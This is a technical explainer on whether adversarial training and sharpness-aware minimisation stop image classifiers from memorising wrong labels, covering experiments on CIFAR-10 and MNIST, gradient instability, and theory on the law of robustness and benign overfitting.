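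| Noise rate | Best, symmetric | Best, BadLabel | Final, symmetric | Final, BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.2% | 76.8% | 82.6% | 75.3% |
| 0.4 | 79.9% | 58.8% | 64.8% | 55.7% |
| 0.6 | 69.8% | 39.6% | 41.4% | 35.7% |
| 0.8 | 43.0% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |

At a noise rate of 0.4, stopping at the best epoch gains 15 percentage points under symmetric noise but only three under BadLabel, because under BadLabel there is no early phase in which the network has learned mainly the correct labels. Adversarial training should have the same difficulty, because the perturbed copies of a mislabelled image agree with those of its mislabelled neighbours, and the features they share are strong enough to survive an attack. These claims about adversarial training are predictions from the mechanism, since the accuracies in the table come from standard training only.

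Honest mistakes can also produce clusters of this kind. If the people labelling a dataset consistently mistake one breed of dog for a wolf, every picture of that breed gets the same wrong label, and a method that relies on the surrounding majority can't correct it.

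## What do the training and test accuracy curves show?

If adversarial training prevents isolated regions from forming, a network should fit far fewer of the wrong labels than of the correct ones, and its test accuracy should not fall as training continues. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with each method on the same noisy data, recorded accuracy after every epoch, and found that both predictions held. However, the curves alone don't establish that smoothing is the cause, because anything that delays the fitting of wrong labels would produce similar curves.

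### The experiments

Zhu and colleagues corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels, using either symmetric or pair flipping. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on randomly cropped and mirrored images. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epoch 30 and again at epoch 60. On MNIST, they used a small convolutional network and a starting rate of 0.01, with the same schedule.

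For adversarial training, the attack started from a random point and took ten PGD steps of 0.007 within a ball of radius 0.031. The steps total 0.07, enough to cross the ball's full width of 0.062. Zhu and colleagues give no separate radius for MNIST in their description of the setup, but they count up to 40 attack steps on MNIST images, so the settings there probably differed.

They plotted natural training accuracy separately for correctly labelled and mislabelled examples. Since accuracy means agreement with the given label, the curve for the mislabelled examples shows how many wrong labels the network has fitted. A single curve for the whole training set would hide this. If the network fits a share a of the correct labels and a share b of the wrong ones, its overall training accuracy at noise rate η is

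$$A=(1-\eta)\,a+\eta\, b$$

At a noise rate of 0.2, a network that fits 90% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones has the same overall accuracy, 76%, as a network that fits 76% of each.

### Training accuracy

Under standard training on CIFAR-10, the two curves start far apart, as expected from the two phases of learning. After epoch 60, accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises rapidly, and by epoch 100 the curves have merged. Under adversarial training, accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises much more slowly after epoch 60, and a large gap remains at the end. This happened at all four noise rates and with both types of noise. The gap was even clearer on MNIST.

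The rapid rise under standard training begins when the learning rate drops for the second time. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, saw something similar in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25% label noise. (SAM is another training method, described below.) Their networks began to fit the wrong labels after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100. A likely reason is that, before the drop, large updates for other images keep undoing what the network learns about any single image. The epoch at which the curves merge seems to depend on the learning-rate schedule, so it is a poor measure of how long standard training resists wrong labels in general.

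Zhu and colleagues also measured training accuracy on perturbed images. The adversarially trained networks again fitted a larger share of the correct labels than of the wrong ones, but the gap was smaller than on unperturbed images. This is unsurprising, because an attack can only remove matches between predictions and training labels that existed before it. If it removed a third of the matches in each group, accuracies of 90% and 30% would fall to 60% and 20%, and the gap would shrink from 60 points to 40.

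At the same noise rate, adversarial training fitted fewer wrong labels under pair flipping than under symmetric flipping. This looks odd, because pair flipping is usually the harder case. One possible explanation is that the network gains less by memorising pair-flipped labels. If 40% of the cats have wrong labels and the network uses only features that all cats share, it does best by giving "cat" a probability of 0.6.

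| | Pair flipping | Symmetric flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the given wrong label | 0.40 | 0.044 |
| Loss of a mislabelled cat | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| Pull on the score of the given label (1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Loss of a correctly labelled cat | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Each pair-flipped label has a smaller loss, so it has less effect on the weights. The losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled cats should also be much closer together under pair flipping, and Zhu and colleagues found that the two groups' losses overlapped at this noise rate. But the same arithmetic applies to standard training, which eventually fit the pair-flipped labels, so it can at most explain why a network fits them more slowly.

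### Test accuracy

Under standard training, natural test accuracy first rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10, most of the fall comes after epoch 60, when the network is memorising the wrong labels, and the fall is steeper at higher noise rates. In the BadLabel experiments, test accuracy under standard training fell similarly, by about 15 percentage points at a symmetric noise rate of 0.4.

Zhu and colleagues saw no obvious fall in natural test accuracy during adversarial training, although robust test accuracy can still drop late in training. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was still lower at higher noise rates. On MNIST, the adversarially trained networks did about as well with noisy labels as without them. With symmetric noise, their test accuracy stayed between roughly 98% and 99.5% after epoch 20. By contrast, noise harmed standard training more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

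Standard training may still give higher natural accuracy than adversarial training, even though adversarial training has a flat test curve. Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy on clean data, and anyone with a small set of trusted labels can stop standard training near its peak accuracy. A fair comparison would therefore measure the final accuracy of adversarial training against the accuracy of standard training at both its best and last epochs.

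The same pattern appears in several networks. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues obtained similar training and test curves for ResNets with 10, 18, 26 and 34 layers. They also trained a much wider network, WRN-32-10, for 120 epochs with less weight decay, using both noise types at rates up to 0.4. Adversarial training again reduced the harm from noise, more so for pair flipping. The wide network is a harder test because extra capacity and longer training make memorisation easier.

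### MNIST with 15% random labels

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set and trained a convolutional network on it. With standard training, the network fitted every label. With adversarial training (ε = 0.3, 30 PGD steps), it misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

This is not evidence that the network ignored the wrong labels. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, 9,000 received random labels. If those labels were drawn from all ten digits, about 900 would have been correct by chance. The counts are then roughly as follows.

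| | Examples | Misclassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 51,900 | 3 | 0.006% |
| Wrong label | 8,100 | 994 | 12.3% |

The network memorised about seven in eight of the wrong labels. If the random draw excluded the true digit, all 9,000 labels were wrong, and the network failed to fit 11.0% of them, or about one in nine.

The 2020 preprint describes the 994 examples as having randomised labels, while the version that Sanyal and colleagues published in 2021 describes them as mislabelled. These descriptions conflict only if the network failed to fit some images whose random label happened to be correct. There were probably very few of these, because the network failed to fit only three of the 51,000 images whose labels were not randomised.

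Nearly every example that the network failed to fit had a wrong label, so failure to fit was a very reliable sign of a labelling error in this dataset. But the network fitted most of the wrongly labelled examples, so most of the errors could not be found this way.

The network likely still fitted so many wrong labels for several reasons, the first of which is geometric. At ε = 0.3, the perturbation balls around two images overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.6. Given the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, a classifier can fit all the original MNIST labels robustly at this radius. Some wrong labels may conflict with the labels of their neighbours, but most probably don't, because MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white and two handwritten digits usually differ by nearly the full range in at least one pixel.

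The network also had ample capacity. The MNIST network that Sanyal and colleagues describe has about 400,000 weights in its convolutional layers alone. Theory does not rule out memorisation under adversarial training either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit their training data and still generalise well.

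The amount of training may matter too. The MNIST networks of Zhu and colleagues showed a large gap after 100 epochs, which is hard to reconcile with a network that memorised seven in eight wrong labels. Their learning rate started at 0.01 and ended at 0.0001. Sanyal and colleagues trained their MNIST network at a rate of 0.1 for 50 epochs and 0.01 for another ten, so their lowest rate equalled the highest rate used by Zhu and colleagues. The larger steps may have helped the network fit wrong labels. Other settings also differed, possibly including the radius and the weight decay, so this comparison cannot identify the cause.

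### Smoothing or slower fitting?

Adversarial training is a harder task than standard training because the worst point in each ball moves as the weights change. After 100 epochs, an adversarially trained network might just be at an earlier stage of the same process. Standard training also has a stage with a large gap, before the network memorises the wrong labels.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy on the mislabelled examples was rising slowly under adversarial training after epoch 60, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Sanyal and colleagues' MNIST network did memorise most of its wrong labels.

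Other evidence suggests that adversarial training slows the fitting of wrong labels much more than the fitting of correct ones. In the MNIST runs of Zhu and colleagues with symmetric noise, the adversarially trained networks had fitted about 99% of the correct labels by around epoch 20. After 80 more epochs, a large share of the wrong labels remained unfitted, while standard training on the same schedule fitted nearly all of them. Adversarial training may still only be delaying the wrong labels, since mislabelled examples are harder to fit under either method.

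It would be better to compare standard and adversarial training when they have fitted the same share of correct labels, because a comparison at the same epoch cannot show whether adversarial training changes which labels the network fits or only slows the fitting. Suppose adversarial training ends with 90% of the correct labels and 25% of the wrong ones fitted. If standard training had also fitted 25% of the wrong labels when it passed 90% of the correct ones, adversarial training would only have slowed the process. If standard training had already fitted 45% of the wrong labels by then, adversarial training would have changed which labels the network fits. Plotting the share of wrong labels fitted against the share of correct labels fitted over the whole of training would avoid relying on a single point, and the adversarial runs should continue until the share of wrong labels fitted stops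 rising.

A second control would replace the PGD perturbations with random ones of the same size. The network would still train on a slightly different copy of each image at every epoch, which by itself makes memorisation harder, but without the search for the worst point. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel, so they should flatten predictions very little. If they still left a similar gap, that would be evidence against the smoothing explanation.

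### Perturbing the weights instead

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a useful comparison because it also trains against a worst case but never perturbs the inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it as a way to find weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\ L(w+e)$$

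where L is the training loss, w the weights and e a change to the weights of length at most ρ. Each update takes two gradient computations. The first finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the method moves the weights a distance ρ that way. It then computes the gradient at the new position, goes back to the original weights and updates them with that gradient.

The 2020 paper reports large gains on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Agnostic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) with the same type of network, a ResNet-32. Standard training overfits in longer runs, so they reported its best results from runs of 200 and 400 epochs. The table shows test accuracy.

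| Noise rate | Standard training, 2020 | SAM, 2020 | Standard training, 2024 | SAM, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84.8% | 95.1% | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| 0.4 | 68.8% | 93.4% | 84.8% | 88.2% |
| 0.6 | 48.2% | 90.5% | 75.1% | 83.4% |
| 0.8 | 26.2% | 77.9% | 54.5% | 61.7% |

At a noise rate of 0.6, SAM's advantage is 42 percentage points in the first comparison and 8 in the second. On CIFAR-100, Nguyen and colleagues found almost no difference at a noise rate of 0.2 and a slightly worse result for SAM at 0.8. Much of the original advantage probably came from a baseline that had already memorised the noise. But SAM itself also did worse in 2024, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation. The later experiments used extra data augmentation and may have computed the weight perturbation over larger groups of images, which tends to weaken SAM.

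In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, without data augmentation or a learning-rate schedule. They used the version of SAM that computes a separate weight perturbation for each training example. Test accuracy peaked at 69.47% with SAM and 52.48% with standard training. Both peaks came in the middle of training and accuracy then fell, so SAM's advantage could not come from the solution that training finally reaches. By the time SAM began to fit the wrong labels, it had fitted more of the correct ones than standard training had. In the earlier epochs, test accuracy closely followed the gap between training accuracy on the correctly labelled examples and on the mislabelled ones.

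A linear classifier with two classes shows one way this can happen. Let z be the score in favour of the given label. The size of an example's gradient is then proportional to σ(−z) = 1/(1 + eᶻ), the probability of the other class. Baek and colleagues showed that SAM changes this factor to

$$\sigma(-z+C),\qquad C=\rho\,\|x\|$$

The change makes every gradient larger, but the proportional increase is greatest for examples that the network already fits. With C = 1, the gradient of a correctly labelled example at z = 3 rises from 0.047 to 0.119, two and a half times as much. The gradient of a mislabelled example at z = −3 rises from 0.953 to 0.982, an increase of 3%. If there are four correct labels for each wrong one, the wrong label's gradient was five times as large as the other four combined and is now only about twice as large, so the correct labels keep their influence for longer.

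Adversarial training does the same thing in a linear classifier. The worst change to the pixels lowers z by ε times the sum of the absolute weights for every example, so the factor again becomes σ(−z + C), with a different C. The gradient also gains a term that shrinks the weights. Neither effect depends on whether the perturbation balls of neighbouring examples overlap. Some of the resistance to wrong labels could therefore come from this reweighting rather than from correctly labelled neighbours.

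In deep networks, the reweighting seems to matter little, at least for SAM. When Baek and colleagues applied SAM's weight perturbation only to the factor of the gradient that measures the error, the best test accuracy was 54.13%, barely above standard training. Applying it only to the other factor, the Jacobian, gave 69.17%, nearly the full gain. For a two-layer linear network, they showed that perturbing the Jacobian acts approximately like a penalty on large activations and large last-layer weights. Adding such a penalty to standard training of the ResNet-18 raised its accuracy to 60.8%, about half of the gain. They attribute this to smaller outputs, which limit how low the loss of a correctly labelled example can go and how high that of a mislabelled one can go, so the correct labels keep more of their influence.

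Luong and colleagues came closer to the matched comparison that is missing for adversarial training. They compared the SAM gradient with the ordinary one, weight by weight, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. For 35–45% of the weights, SAM kept the sign of the gradient but made it smaller. Late in training, the ordinary gradient on these weights pointed largely in the same direction as the gradient from the mislabelled examples alone, with a cosine similarity of up to about 0.7. They then restored the ordinary gradient for just these weights and left the rest of SAM unchanged. By the last epoch, the network fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under full SAM, while its accuracy on the correctly labelled examples stayed comparable. A general slowdown would have affected both groups, so SAM must specifically limit the fitting of wrong labels.

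SAM also achieves this without lowering natural accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10, Luong and colleagues measured 96.04% with SAM and 95.18% with standard training. A method can therefore resist wrong labels without training the network to keep its predictions constant around each image, so a gap between the training curves is not by itself evidence of smoothing in input space. SAM and adversarial training may resist wrong labels for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues plotted how the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values, and found a flatter surface after adversarial training than after standard training. But the plots cover few of the possible weight changes, and Baek and colleagues doubt that flatness at the end of training explains even SAM's results.

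Researchers who add label noise themselves know which labels are wrong, so they could run an experiment like that of Luong and colleagues on adversarial training. They could perturb only the correctly labelled examples and train on the mislabelled ones unchanged. If the perturbed copies of correctly labelled neighbours smooth the decision boundary, as Zhu and colleagues propose, the network should still fail to fit most of the wrong labels. If the main obstacle is that the network has to fit each wrong label throughout the ball around its example, the wrong labels should become easy to memorise again, and perturbing only the mislabelled examples should be enough to prevent the network from memorising them.

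## Can adversarial training memorise wrong labels after all?

Adversarial training can memorise wrong labels, even when every label in the training set is random. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dong and colleagues, TRADES memorised the random labels and PGD-AT did not, although both trained the same network on the same data. The network therefore had enough capacity to memorise the labels, and PGD-AT failed because of how its training proceeds.

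### Completely random labels

Dong and colleagues gave each training image a label drawn uniformly from the ten classes. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with about 36.5 million weights, with perturbations bounded by ε = 8/255. With the true labels, both PGD-AT and TRADES reached almost 100% natural and robust training accuracy. With random labels, PGD-AT failed to converge. The table shows the results for TRADES with β = 6.

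| Labels | Regularisation | Natural training accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Natural test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | none | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| True | augmentation and weight decay | 99.50% | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random | none | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| Random | weight decay | 99.84% | 99.53% | 10.13% | 0.23% |
| Random | dropout | 99.15% | 92.23% | 9.04% | 0.17% |
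| Random | augmentation | 99.36% | 86.10% | 9.71% | 0.24% |
| Random | augmentation and weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not significantly affect the network's ability to memorise. This is true of natural training accuracy, which stays above 99% throughout, but not of robust training accuracy. Augmentation and weight decay together lower robust training accuracy by 30 percentage points with random labels, and by only about two with true ones. Ordinary regularisation therefore hindered robust memorisation, although longer training might have closed the gap.

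The last column shows that the smoothing is local, with predictions staying constant around the training images and almost nowhere else. Because the network was trained on random labels, it matched the true class of test images only by chance, 9.79% of the time. Under attack, this fell to 0.15%.

TRADES also fitted random labels on CIFAR-100, with two other architectures, and with perturbations limited by their Euclidean length. On SVHN it converged but did not reach 100% training accuracy, probably in part because SVHN contains near-duplicate images, and most such pairs get conflicting random labels.

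The size of the ball also matters. On CIFAR-10, TRADES still fitted the random labels at ε = 16/255. At 32/255, neither method came close to full robust training accuracy, even with the true labels. Balls of that radius overlap if two images are within 0.25 of each other, but with random labels, the nearest differently labelled image is 0.476 away on average. So overlap can explain only some of the failures, and the rest must come from the training.

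### Gradient instability

Dong and colleagues tried to make PGD-AT converge on random labels by using larger networks, a single-step attack, other optimisers and other learning rates, but none of these changes worked. Training converged only when they reduced the perturbation radius to 1/255, and it failed at 2/255 and above.

They attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Let L(θ) be the loss on an unperturbed training example and J(θ) the loss at the worst point in its ball. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most Kr. Then, for any two settings of the weights,

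$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The worst point lies within ε of the centre, so the gradient there differs from the gradient at the centre by at most εK. This bound applies at both θ₁ and θ₂, which gives the 2εK term. If θ₁ and θ₂ are almost equal, the first term on the right nearly vanishes but 2εK does not, so the adversarial gradient may jump after a tiny update.

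Such a jump occurs in a classifier with a single weight w. Its score for the given label is wx, and its loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷˣ). A training input is at x = 0.02, and ε = 0.03. Near w = 0, the gradient is −x′/2, where x′ is the input the update uses.

- If w is slightly positive, the attack moves the input to −0.01. The gradient is +0.005, and the update lowers w.
- If w is slightly negative, the attack moves the input to 0.05. The gradient is −0.025, and the update raises w.

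Both updates push the weight back to zero, so PGD-AT learns nothing from this example. The gradient jumps by 0.03, which equals 2εK because K is ½ here.

With TRADES, by contrast, the weight grows from zero, because the ordinary loss has a gradient of −0.01 on both sides of zero and the penalty has no slope at w = 0, where the classifier makes the same prediction everywhere. With β = 6, the weight settles at about 7. The classifier then predicts the given label at the training input, but not throughout the ball. A classifier with one weight can do no better, but a deep network can find features that hold across the whole ball.

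The inequality allows a jump but does not prove that one occurs. Dong and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES with a different constant, so the theorem alone can't explain why TRADES converges and PGD-AT fails. Their measurements are better evidence. They moved the weights of an untrained network a little in a random direction and recomputed the attacks. The PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and of the ordinary loss changed gradually. During PGD-AT training, the gradients for the same data also pointed in less similar directions from one epoch to the next. In TRADES, the gradient of the penalty was much smaller than that of the ordinary loss at first and larger later, which fits the fact that TRADES memorises natural inputs before perturbed ones.

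They then tested the explanation by training on a mixture of the two losses:

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta)+\gamma\,J(\theta)$$

They raised γ gradually from 0 to 1, so that training began as standard training and ended as PGD-AT. The network now memorised the random labels. This shows that weights that robustly fit every random label also exist for the PGD-AT objective, but PGD-AT doesn't reach them from a random start. The experiment doesn't isolate instability as the cause, because the gradual schedule also gives the network an easier task first. The result suggests that PGD-AT could lose some of its resistance to wrong labels if it starts from a network that standard training has already fitted to them.

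### Partly corrupted labels

With moderate label noise, PGD-AT converges. Dong and colleagues trained networks with both methods at several noise rates, using weight decay and augmentation, and found the same two phases as in standard training. Test accuracy peaked before the network fitted the noisy training set, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the noise rate. Zhu and colleagues saw no obvious fall in natural test accuracy, possibly because they stopped training while the networks were still slowly fitting more of the wrong labels.

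PGD-AT failed to converge at a noise rate of 80%. To find out why, Dong and colleagues compared gradients on 100 correctly labelled and 100 mislabelled training images. Under standard training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first, which helped the network learn the classes. Under PGD-AT, the two groups' gradients were almost the same size, so the unstable gradients from the many wrong labels could outweigh the useful ones. On this account, PGD-AT avoids memorising such noisy data only because it can no longer learn from the correct labels.

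A network can recover after memorising wrong labels. Dong and colleagues trained a network on random labels with TRADES, then retrained it on the true ones. With plain gradient descent, the retrained network did worse than one trained from scratch. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum, the two reached nearly the same test accuracy.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved the law of robustness, a lower bound on how steep a function must be if it fits noisy labels. The Lipschitz constant Lip(f) is the largest change in the output per unit of distance anywhere in input space. For n training examples in d dimensions, a function with p weights and labels with noise variance σ², they showed that with high probability

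$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\nu\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\nu}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The condition on the left means that the training error is below the noise level by a margin ν, which is possible only if the function fits some of the noise. Keeping the slope at about 1 takes on the order of nd weights, whereas fitting without a limit on the slope takes about n.

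The proof is simplest for random labels of +1 and −1. The main assumption, isoperimetry, is that a function with a limited slope stays close to its average on nearly all of the data, as happens with Gaussian inputs in high dimensions. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. At least one of the two has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). Fitting n random labels requires this rare event for a constant share of the examples, so the probability is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, and the chance that any of them fits is at most

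$$\exp\Big(p-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)$$

This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L².

A simple construction nearly matches the bound. If the inputs are at least a distance of 1 apart, a function can store all n inputs and their labels in n(d + 1) numbers and place a smooth bump of the right sign around each input. Each bump is an isolated region. With fewer numbers, the function can store a lower-dimensional projection of each input, but the projected inputs lie closer together, so the bumps must be steeper.

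For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and applies when labels are ±1 chosen at random and inputs are scaled to a length of about 1.

| Network | Weights | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per image | 50,000 | 55 |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 9.7 |
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 3.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | about 36.5 million | 2.1 |
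| One weight per image and dimension | 154 million | 1 |

The WRN-28-10 that memorised random labels under TRADES has about nd/4 weights. Taken at face value, the law allows a network of that size to fit the labels with a slope only about twice that of the largest network in the table, so the experiment is consistent with the law.

Fitting fewer wrong labels takes fewer weights. If noise flips labels of ±1 at a rate η, the noise variance is 4η(1 − η), and fitting every label with a slope of 1 takes about 4η(1 − η)nd weights. That is 98 million weights at a noise rate of 0.2 and 12 million at 0.02.

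### Limits of the law

These numbers depend on what d means for real images. Pixels are strongly correlated, so the data may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 100, nd would be 5 million, and a ResNet-18 has more parameters than that.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with results from Mądry's group, which had used adversarial training on MNIST. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million weights. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because MNIST has little label noise and the experiment measured accuracy on new images instead of the slope.

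The law also defines smoothness using Euclidean distance, while most adversarial training experiments limit the largest change to any pixel. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar result for that measure of distance but did not prove one. More importantly, the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest place in the whole input space, while adversarial training flattens predictions only inside balls around the training inputs. A function can fit noisy labels with an exponentially small average squared slope. The average steepness that Yang and colleagues measured could therefore be low even in a network with too few weights for a low Lipschitz constant.

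Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this freedom in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* to prove that networks with only slightly more weights than training examples can have almost no adversarial training error and still generalise robustly. They assume well-separated classes, fairly high-quality labels, a small perturbation and a smooth true function. Such a network may be steep between the balls, so the result doesn't contradict the law. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

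*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed the isoperimetry assumption and showed that, for any bounded data and any number of weights, the slope must be at least of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000^(1/3072), or about 1.004, which rules out almost nothing. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, kept the original bound for data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, provided that the number of weights, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. The WRN-28-10 exceeds this limit, with 730 weights per training image. Above the limit, the guaranteed slope can be multiplied by about √(n/p), and Peter constructed data for which this happens. For this network the bound would drop from 2.1 to less than 0.1. The law therefore constrains large image networks very little unless image data concentrates almost as tightly as Gaussian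 data.

The theory is now nearly complete for two-layer networks, the subject of the original conjecture. According to Peter, Shmalo proved the conjecture in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for all continuous piecewise-linear activations and with no limit on the size of the weights. A large network is still not necessarily robust. Peter also cites work on random-feature models, which train only their last layer and remain non-robust at every size.

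### From smoothness to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust accuracy on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two with a short argument. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, an attack of Euclidean length ε can change its output by at most Lε. Let R be its mean squared error on the unperturbed training set. Its error on the attacked training set is then at most (√R + Lε)². On new data with the same label noise, the error is at least σ², since no function can predict fresh noise. The difference between the two is therefore at least

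$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2$$

With labels of ±1 and a noise rate of 0.2, σ² is 0.64. If ε = 0.1 and a function with L = 2 fits every training label, its robust error on new data must exceed its robust training error by at least 0.60. At L = 8 no gap is guaranteed, because attacks on the training set may then succeed as well.

This gap doesn't imply that memorisation harms the predictions. More and colleagues measure error on new data against noisy labels, so even a function that predicts the true class of every new example would show the gap if it had fitted the noise in its training set. They also tried to use the gap to derive a stronger bound on the slope. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recovered the same order, n^(1/d). The bound depended on the perturbation radius only when they restricted the analysis to functions with a small loss.

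### How a robust classifier can fit every wrong label

In some settings, adversarial training provably fits wrong labels without losing accuracy or robustness on new data. The standard model for these proofs has two classes, +1 and −1. An input of class y is yμ + ξ, where μ is a fixed signal vector and ξ is random noise with variance about 1 in each of d dimensions. Some labels are then flipped.

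If a linear classifier starts from zero weights and trains on 100 examples, ten of them mislabelled, in 20,000 dimensions with a signal of length 10, its first gradient step points along the sum of all inputs multiplied by their given labels. The 90 correctly labelled examples each add the signal to this sum and the ten mislabelled ones each subtract it, which leaves 80 copies of the signal. The noise of each example appears once.

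- **A new input.** The signal contributes 80 × 10² = 8,000 to the score of the true class. Random noise shifts this by about 1,600 in either direction.
- **A mislabelled training input.** The signal contributes −8,000 to the score of the given label. But the input's own noise is part of the weights and contributes its squared length, about 20,000, so the total is about +12,000.
- **An attack of Euclidean length 1.** It can lower any score by the length of the weight vector, which is about 1,600.

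The classifier therefore fits all ten wrong labels, and no attack of this size can change its predictions on them. It misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs under the same attack. A linear classifier has only one flat boundary, so it cannot form isolated regions around the mislabelled examples. They lie on the wrong side of the boundary because of their own noise.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* makes this argument rigorous for linear classifiers, with perturbations measured in any p-norm for finite p. The theorem assumes that d is at least of order n² log n and that the perturbation is smaller than the margin by which the training classes can be separated. If the signal is also strong enough, the natural error comes close to the noise rate, which is the lowest possible error when the test labels are noisy too. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in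 *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that the earlier paper did not show that the trained classifier has a small robust training error, so the classifier may not have fitted the noise robustly.

Wang and colleagues closed this gap for two-layer networks. For a noise rate η and perturbations of Euclidean length ε up to ‖μ‖, adversarial training reaches zero robust training error. If ε is also small enough for the bracket below to stay positive, the robust test error is at most

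$$\eta+2\exp\Big(-c\,\|\mu\|^2\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big)$$

where c and C are constants. More data and a longer signal lower the bound, and a larger perturbation raises it. In the proof, adversarial training follows nearly the same path as standard training, and it fits every training label after the first step. In this regime it therefore offers no protection against memorisation.

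They also trained a network on 100 synthetic examples with a noise rate of 0.1. It reached 100% robust training accuracy, and its robust test error approached 0.1 when the signal was strong enough. Some of these runs used only 500 to 1,500 dimensions, far fewer than n² = 10,000, so the effect seems to hold beyond the theorem's conditions. The trends on MNIST were the same.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* extends the theory to a simplified transformer that receives an image as one signal patch and several noise patches. With small perturbations, adversarial training stays close to standard training. With moderate ones, the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the model acts like a linear classifier. With large ones, the model generalises poorly. The model fits its training data almost perfectly, but all of that data is correctly labelled, so the result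 is not evidence that transformers can memorise wrong labels harmlessly.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Sanyal and colleagues' proof that fitting noise makes a classifier attackable applies to different data from the results above, which seem to prove the opposite. Their theorem requires enough training examples that most new inputs lie within the attack radius of a mislabelled one. In the linear example, two inputs of the same class are about 200 apart and the attack has length 1, so an attacker can't move a new input anywhere near a mislabelled example. Covering such data would take vastly more than 100 balls of radius ½.

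Distance alone is not enough, because the weights that fit the noise can also make a classifier fragile, as in the linear regression of Hao and Zhang. With n examples and noise of variance σ², an attack of length ε can shift predictions by about

$$\varepsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac nT}$$

where T is again the total variance of the inputs in the directions that the model uses to fit the noise. In their setting T stays small as n grows, and the shift in the earlier example was 5. In the signal-and-noise model T is about d, so the linear example gives about 0.04. The conditions of Wang and colleagues guarantee a small value in general, because d must be much larger than n‖μ‖² and ε can't exceed ‖μ‖.

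| | Noise brings vulnerability (Sanyal and colleagues) | Noise is harmless (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension and sample size | enough examples to put a wrong label in every dense ball | d at least of order n² | d = 3,072, n = 50,000 |
| Perturbation | reaches a mislabelled example from most inputs | at most the length of the signal, and far below the distance between inputs | ε = 0.031, average distance to the nearest differently labelled image 0.476 under random labels |

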